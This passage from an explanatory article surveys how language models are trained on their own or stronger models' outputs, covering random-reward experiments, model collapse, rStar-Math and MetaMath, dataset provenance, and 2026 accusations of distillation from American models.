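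In a more useful experiment, they replaced a limited number of the self-selected responses with answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, and measured accuracy on the training questions. The last column averages accuracy across three schedules, which added DeepSeek-V3's answers at the start, evenly or late.

| Model and task | Before training | Own responses only | With some DeepSeek-V3 answers |
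|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, MATH | 30.3% | 45.1% | 46.2% |
| Phi-4-mini, GSM8K | 73.4% | 88.5% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 36.0% | 49.2% | 52.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 63.1% | 88.7% | 87.9% |

The schedule made little difference, as the equations predict. DeepSeek-V3 helped on MATH, where it was right 60% of the time, but not on GSM8K, where its 91% accuracy was barely better than what the small models reached without it. Using more of its answers might have helped more.

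### Why facts are different

*Mind the Gap* found almost no gap on trivia, but more recent work suggests one exists for facts a model has only partly learned. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. Every model learned to recognise correct statements before it learned to produce the answers. When the models then trained on unrelated facts, they forgot how to produce the answers much faster than how to recognise them.

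Large commercial models show a similar pattern. For basketball scores from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of the correct scores it was shown and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. If those rates applied to its own answers, keeping only the ones it accepted would raise accuracy to $0.40/(0.40+0.06)$, or about 87%. The real gain would probably be smaller, since Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong scores, and a model is likely to accept more of its own mistakes. The researchers did not test whether training on such checks works.

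When the researchers replaced an invented fact with a new version, the models produced the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. A model that filters its own training data could therefore approve outdated answers. More sampling or checking doesn't fix this, because neither provides the information that the old fact has expired.

### Does training on verified outputs add new abilities?

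If a base model already solves a problem occasionally, training may only make that solution more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argues that this is mostly what happens, even with reliable answer keys and unit tests. It compared pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in $k$ attempts, before and after reinforcement learning for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32B base model solved about 9% more of the problems at $k=128$ than its trained version.

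A simple example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but with 256 attempts the base model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model solves only A. In one of the paper's experiments, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

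Lucky guesses explain only part of the base models' success. A manual check of the base model's reasoning on the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. The pattern also appeared in programming, where passing all the tests by luck is difficult. The trained models' less varied output was part of the cause, but sampling them at a higher temperature to restore variety did not eliminate the difference. The base model also assigned quite high probability to the trained model's solutions, so they were similar to what it could already produce.

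There are two good reasons not to treat this as a general limit. First, pass@256 counts a problem as solved even if 255 attempts fail, and someone without an answer key may be unable to find the correct one. For that person, a rise in pass@1 is a real gain in ability. Second, whether a solution is "already present in the base model" is a matter of degree. The paper concedes that even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts, and a solution that appears once in a million samples is not much use until training makes it common.

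The length and design of training may matter too. The 2025 experiments used models of up to 32 billion parameters, and the paper leaves open whether much more training would let a trained model overtake its base. Nvidia researchers replied the same year with *ProRL*, which reports that prolonged reinforcement learning let a small model solve some problems that its base model failed on every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum, which controls the order or difficulty of problems, can also take a model beyond its base. This could work because, as the three-step problem above suggests, each step becomes reliable on problems where the model can already succeed.

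Some offline loops, including ReST^EM and Costello and colleagues' method, raised pass@k. Those tests used far fewer than 256 attempts, so they don't settle the question. The evidence suggests that short training on a fixed set of problems mostly makes existing solutions more likely, while longer or better-planned training can sometimes help the model find new ones.

### When random rewards work

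If training mostly draws out existing ability, the rewards may not need to be very informative. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) recounts that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which carry no information, raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent test, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

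This is strange because random rewards should cancel out. If a coin toss decides each reward, a solution's GRPO weight is positive as often as it is negative, whether the solution is right or wrong. Researchers have proposed three explanations:

- **Clipping.** GRPO's cap on changes to a token's probability may favor tokens that were already likely, and so strengthen Qwen's habit of reasoning in a code-like style.
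- **Contamination.** Qwen may have seen the test problems in pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a clean test, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
- **Model strength.** A stronger model writes fewer wrong solutions, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that contamination doesn't explain its own results, because its training data isn't in the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. It finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are.

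Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that none of these explanations was enough. They used newly generated arithmetic problems, which makes memorised answers an unlikely cause. They compared two saved versions of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of general pretraining and one trained on a further 5 billion tokens from a more carefully chosen mixture. They then trained both versions on the same solutions with the same random rewards, in 16 paired runs for each set of solutions.

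| Who wrote the solutions | Average gain, earlier version | Average gain, later version |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later version | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The later version gained more in both cases, so the quality of the solutions can't fully explain the difference. Some property of the model also affected how much it improved. This property can't be inferred from a model's score. Two OLMo versions that scored 3.5% on the arithmetic problems reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards.

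Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, one run raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run went above 23%. The instruction seems to have brought out a way of working that some of the random updates then strengthened.

The best runs make this method look more effective than it is. In one set of 16 runs, one rose from 13.5% to 80%, but the average gain was 4.5 points. Choosing the best run requires knowing the correct answers, so a developer without an answer key couldn't rely on this method. The results do show that a higher score after self-training is weak evidence that the rewards taught the model anything. A comparison run with random rewards would help show how much of the gain came from the rewards.

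### Model collapse

When models train on the outputs of earlier models over many generations, their own outputs can come to resemble the original data less, a process called model collapse (Shumailov et al., 2024). Rare material disappears first, and the outputs then become more uniform and less accurate.

The basic cause is that every dataset is a finite sample. Suppose a phrase occurs in one of every 1,000 sentences. A sample of 1,000 sentences will contain no example of it 37% of the time. A model that copies the frequencies in such a sample never writes the phrase, and neither does any later model trained only on its outputs. Common phrases also become more or less frequent by chance, but they are much less likely to disappear in one round. Real networks add further errors because they never match their training data exactly.

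Training a model on its own unfiltered samples does not change it on average, but random errors build up from one generation to the next, and nothing corrects them.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied that developers don't have to throw away the original data. Suppose a phrase has frequency $p$ and each generation adds $n$ sentences to a growing pool. Batch $t$ makes up only $1/t$ of the pool, so the variance it adds is divided by $t^2$. The total variance in the phrase's frequency is then at most

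$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\left(1+\frac14+\frac19+\cdots\right)\approx 1.64\cdot\frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

If each new batch is added to the old data, the variance stays below 1.65 times that of the original sample, however many generations follow. Replacing the old data with each new batch adds nearly $p(1-p)/n$ per generation at first, so ten batches produce almost ten times the original variance. This simplified model leaves out filtering and network errors, but it shows why keeping old data helps so much.

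Keeping the original data prevents drift but doesn't improve the model's outputs. Feng and colleagues (2024) proposed verifying synthetic data before training on it, which can both prevent drift and improve the outputs. A verifier that accepts right answers more often than wrong ones steers each generation toward right answers. It can still reduce variety if it rejects unusual but correct answers, as a model judging its own work may do.

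STaR meets the condition on verification but only partly meets the condition on original data. The human-written questions and answers stay the same, but new rationales replace the old ones in each round. Restarting from the original pretrained model each round limits the build-up of errors in the weights, though flawed rationales that reach the correct answer can still enter the training data.

ReST comes closer to meeting the condition on original data because its training set includes human translations. But its reward model is a less reliable verifier than an answer key, and each round continues from the latest model, so errors can build up in the weights. Developers usually stop both methods after a few rounds, which leaves little time for the slow collapse that Shumailov and colleagues described.

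### When a stronger teacher is the answer

The pass@k results for distillation from DeepSeek-R1 suggest that a stronger teacher helps most when the student almost never finds a correct solution. Human-written solutions could also help then, and easier practice problems may be enough if the student has all the necessary skills but rarely combines them. If the student lacks a fact, it needs a reliable text containing that fact, which could come from a stronger model or another source.

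When the verifier is the weak point, an answer key or a set of tests can work better than a stronger model, as an answer key did in *Mind the Gap*. For tasks without an answer key, such as judging an essay, a stronger judge is still likely to help because the gap grows with the verifier's ability.

If the model has mastered its questions, it needs harder ones. In Hui and colleagues' experiments, small models wrote harder questions at least as well as large ones did, though a much larger model supplied the answers. A program that can check answers to new questions, as Python did in Absolute Zero, would remove the need for a teacher to answer them.

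## How much do published datasets and released models owe to stronger models?

Most of the systems traced below, including one whose developers say they avoided distillation, used a stronger model at some stage. Readers can usually learn from published papers which people or models wrote the questions and solutions and which judged them. The history of the starting model is much harder to trace, and for commercial models outsiders have to infer almost everything.

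### rStar-Math and its first round

Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *rStar-Math*, trained small models at Microsoft to rival OpenAI's o1-preview in mathematics, "without distillation from superior models". Their method builds each solution one step at a time with Monte Carlo tree search, a relative of the search in expert iteration:

1. The model proposes several versions of the next step, each with a line of reasoning and some Python code. The software drops any version whose code fails to run.
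2. The search continues from promising steps until it reaches a final answer. A correct answer adds 1 to the score of every step on the path, and a wrong one subtracts 1.
3. After many such paths, the two correct solutions with the highest average step scores go into the training set.
4. A second model learns from pairs of high- and low-scoring steps to judge steps directly. From the third round on, it guides the search.

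These checks would still keep "15 − 3 = 12" for the baker's problem, because the code runs and the answer is right.

Guan and colleagues ran four rounds on 747,000 problems with known answers. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a 236-billion-parameter model, wrote the solutions for the first round. The student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, generated its own from the second round on. The table gives accuracy with one answer per problem and no search.

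| Model | MATH | AIME 2024 | Olympiad Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training | 58.8% | 0.0% | 21.8% |
| After round 1 (the larger model's solutions) | 69.6% | 3.3% | 34.7% |
| After round 2 | 73.6% | 10.0% | 39.0% |
| After round 3 | 75.8% | 16.7% | 44.1% |
| After round 4 | 78.4% | 26.7% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 75.3% | 13.3% | 37.6% |

The round with a teacher produced a little over half of the total gain on MATH and about half on Olympiad Bench, but on AIME it added only one problem out of 30. The student then overtook its teacher on all three tests, so the teacher's performance did not limit the student's. The better-known score of 90.0% on MATH comes from searching through 64 solutions at test time.

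The later rounds also solved much harder problems. The 236B model solved 21% of the Olympiad-level training problems, and by the fourth round the student and its step judge solved 81%. Part of that increase came from extra search, since the first round used 8 attempts per problem and the last used up to 128 on problems that remained unsolved.

The loop could probably have started without the larger model, though more slowly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already solved most of MATH by itself, far above the level STaR needed to start. Measuring how much starting with the larger model helped would require a run whose first round used the student's own solutions.

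Competition problems were scarce, so Guan and colleagues also used GPT-4 to write new ones based on problems from MATH and two American contests. Because GPT-4 often produced unsolvable problems or wrong solutions, they had it solve each new problem ten times and kept those where at least three solutions agreed. Part of the answer key therefore comes from agreement among GPT-4's own solutions. When they examined 20 of the problems that remained unsolved after four rounds, 19 had wrong answers in the key.

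Only Qwen2.5-Math-7B went through the four rounds. The other three students, including the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi3-mini, trained on solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's final round. For Phi3-mini, this is ordinary distillation from a model nearly twice its size, although the abstract presents its gain as a result of "self-evolution".

### MetaMath's bootstrapped questions

Many of rStar-Math's problems came from MetaMathQA, a dataset that Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *MetaMath: Bootstrap Your Own Mathematical Questions for Large Language Models*. They bootstrapped the dataset with GPT-3.5-Turbo, which rephrased the questions and wrote all the solutions, and then trained LLaMA-2 models on it.

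Yu and colleagues produced 395,000 examples from the roughly 15,000 training questions in GSM8K and MATH. About 155,000 are new solutions to the original questions, and 130,000 are rephrased questions with solutions. The remaining 110,000 are backward questions, which give the original answer and ask for a number that has been hidden. The baker's problem would become: "A baker fills x trays with 6 rolls each. She sells 15 rolls and then bakes 3 more. She now has 12 rolls. What is x?"

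The answer to a backward question is already known, because the hidden number (here 4) was in the original question. Backward questions also offer some protection against false positives. A model that ignores the trays can get 12 by luck in the original problem, but it can't work out the number of trays without reasoning about them.

The data here depended heavily on human answer keys. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 80.7% of the original training questions correctly and 76.3% of the rephrased ones, and Yu and colleagues discarded the solutions that didn't match the keys. Training on the filtered data raised LLaMA-2-7B from 14.6% to 66.5% on GSM8K. The 70B student reached 82.3%, slightly above its teacher's 80.8%, which is less surprising given that the student wasn't trained on the teacher's wrong answers.

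By 2025, this data was no longer much use for training a strong student model. When Guan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MetaMath, its MATH score fell from 58.8% to 55.2%. Fine-tuning it instead on correct solutions sampled at random from their own third-round model raised the score to 72.4%. The two datasets cover different problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of which model wrote the solutions. Guan and colleagues also describe MetaMath as GPT-4 data, although its solutions came from GPT-3.5-Turbo.

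### Who did what

OpenThoughts3, a public dataset of 1.2 million reasoning examples, is openly distilled from QwQ-32B, which wrote its solutions. Stronger models also contributed to the questions. The mathematics questions come from an earlier Nvidia collection, for which Llama 3.1 405B wrote new problems modelled on MATH.

DeepSeek-R1 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters. Its developers report that most of the solutions used to train it came from earlier versions of the model. The table shows what each system's developers reported, with STaR and Absolute Zero included for comparison.

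| System | Questions | Solutions | Judgement | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | People | The student | Human answer key | GPT-J |
| MetaMath | People and GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Human answer keys | LLaMA-2 |
| rStar-Math | People, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 | A 236B DeepSeek model, then the student | Answer keys (partly from GPT-4), Python and a 7B step judge | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
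| OpenThoughts3 | People and Llama 3.1 405B | QwQ-32B | No filter on the solutions | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mostly people | Mostly earlier versions of itself | Answer keys, tests and DeepSeek's own models | DeepSeek-V3-Base |
| Absolute Zero | The student | The student | Python | Qwen programming models |

Absolute Zero depends least on stronger models in the first three columns, where its own model and a Python interpreter did everything. Whether it had a teacher therefore depends on the last column.

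### Why the starting model is hardest to audit

Anyone can read a published dataset, and its filter is usually simple enough to rerun. But developers normally release a starting model without its training text. Even when they publish that text, web pages written by ChatGPT aren't labeled as such.

Developers include some of this text on purpose. According to Alibaba's technical report on Qwen2.5-Math, an earlier model, Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct, wrote some of the mathematical text used for pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was the student in rStar-Math and in the experiments with majority voting and random rewards, so all of these experiments began with a model that had already learned from a teacher about ten times its size. Developers also add model-written text during mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning that uses a smaller and more carefully chosen data mixture.

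Text written by other models can also enter training data by accident. DeepSeek says it trained V3-Base on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data. But it found that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI models, and says the base model may have learned from them indirectly.

A model can learn a lot from text written by other models even if that text is a tiny share of its pretraining corpus. If models wrote 0.1% of a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, that would be 10 billion tokens, about 2,000 times as many as the 4.7 million in the *s1* dataset. This doesn't mean 2,000 times the effect, because scattered web answers are much less useful per token than a thousand selected solutions.

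Tests on a finished model can rule out only some kinds of earlier help from stronger models. DeepSeek tested Qwen2-Math-7B, which predates the first reasoning model and so could not have copied long reasoning from one, but it could still have learned from GPT-4's shorter solutions. A model's training history can also change the result greatly, as the random-reward experiments on two versions of OLMo-2 showed.

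A claim that a model taught itself is therefore safest when limited to one stage of training. Such claims are easier to check for models with published training data, such as OLMo, though someone still has to work out which of the training documents a model wrote.

### The dispute over American models

In 2026, American companies and officials accused Chinese developers of training on the outputs of American models without permission. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude to three companies. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, Moonshot AI for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000.

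According to Anthropic, the companies used Claude in most of the roles in the table. They collected its responses as training text, had it write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and used it to generate tasks for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also had Claude grade responses against a list of criteria, as a reward model would.

Anthropic can count and read these exchanges, so its figures are good evidence of what people asked Claude to do. Its evidence for which companies were involved is less direct. It identified them from technical records and, in some cases, with help from other firms that had seen the same activity, and it says it has high confidence in the identifications. Anthropic can't see which responses the companies trained on or how much their models improved, so its claim that their progress depends "in significant part" on American models is an inference. Anthropic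 also competes with these companies and supports restricting their access to chips.

The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of their effect. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the 800,000 samples it used to distil R1 into smaller models, but *s1* got a large gain from only 1,000 examples. Even a small collection can matter if the student is strong and the examples are well chosen.

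Anthropic later attributed a much larger number of exchanges to Alibaba, more than 151 million between May and July 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had Claude answer some of their own customers' live conversations and then used the answers as training data.

The strongest accusation came in September, when three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued a joint advisory about distillation by Chinese companies. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development. They also argued that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

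The agencies may have intelligence they can't publish, and their accusation shows what the US government believes. But they infer the importance of distillation from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much effort the companies put in rather than how much they gained.

One of the agencies' lists also has a problem with dates. It includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the American models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, after that period and months after R1's release in January. The agencies may have been counting later updates to DeepSeek's models, but neither GPT-5 nor Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have helped train the original R1.

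Reuters looked for evidence in more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents from Chinese organisations, as AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) reports. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models.

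This is the best evidence that the practice is common, because the people doing it described it openly. It is weaker evidence about the companies' leading models, since the published projects are fairly small and cover particular skills. Chinese government documents encourage distillation in general, but they contain no instruction for companies to distil American models.

Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when US officials raised the matter in July, according to a US official familiar with the talks. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments. China's commerce ministry said that month that "many American artificial intelligence enterprises have distilled Chinese models", in a statement quoted in CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

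In one public example, Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, used Alibaba's Qwen3-8B as a teacher in its work on on-policy distillation. Alibaba released Qwen3 under a licence that allows such use, whereas Anthropic says the exchanges with Claude broke its terms.

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason China is narrowing the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three sources were anonymous, and the AsiaOne article includes no measurements to support either view.

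The technical evidence fits the second view better. R1-Zero's large gains in competition mathematics came from reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, and other researchers have since achieved similarly large gains with the same algorithm. Text from American models could have made the base model easier to improve, or provided some of the later training data. But copied answers don't give a developer a strong base model or the ability to train it, and both are still necessary.

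New defences against distillation may provide a better test. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. If distillation is the main reason for Chinese progress and these defences hold, the next Chinese models should fall further behind. The result will be hard to interpret, because developers can keep using data they already have and turn to other teacher models.

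### What the terms of use restrict

According to AsiaOne, OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict training competing systems without its permission. These are conditions each company sets for its customers. Distillation itself is not illegal, and both companies are free to distil their own models.

Publishing teacher-written data lets others use it in ways the teacher's terms may forbid. A university group may use GPT-4's solutions for a research project that competes with nobody, but a company could download the same file and train a commercial chatbot on it. The group can't give that company permission on OpenAI's behalf. Whether OpenAI's terms bind someone who only downloaded the file may depend on the country. Taori and colleagues ruled out commercial use of Alpaca partly because text-davinci-003 had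 written its training data.

Using an open-weight teacher avoids much of this uncertainty, though its licence can still impose conditions. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence, for example, requires anyone who distributes a model trained on Llama 3.1's outputs to start the model's name with "Llama".

These conditions are easy to lose track of when one dataset draws on another. Someone who reuses rStar-Math's problems may be using text from both GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, even though the student model wrote most of the solutions. To know which terms might apply, they would need a record of which model wrote each question and solution, and few datasets include one.
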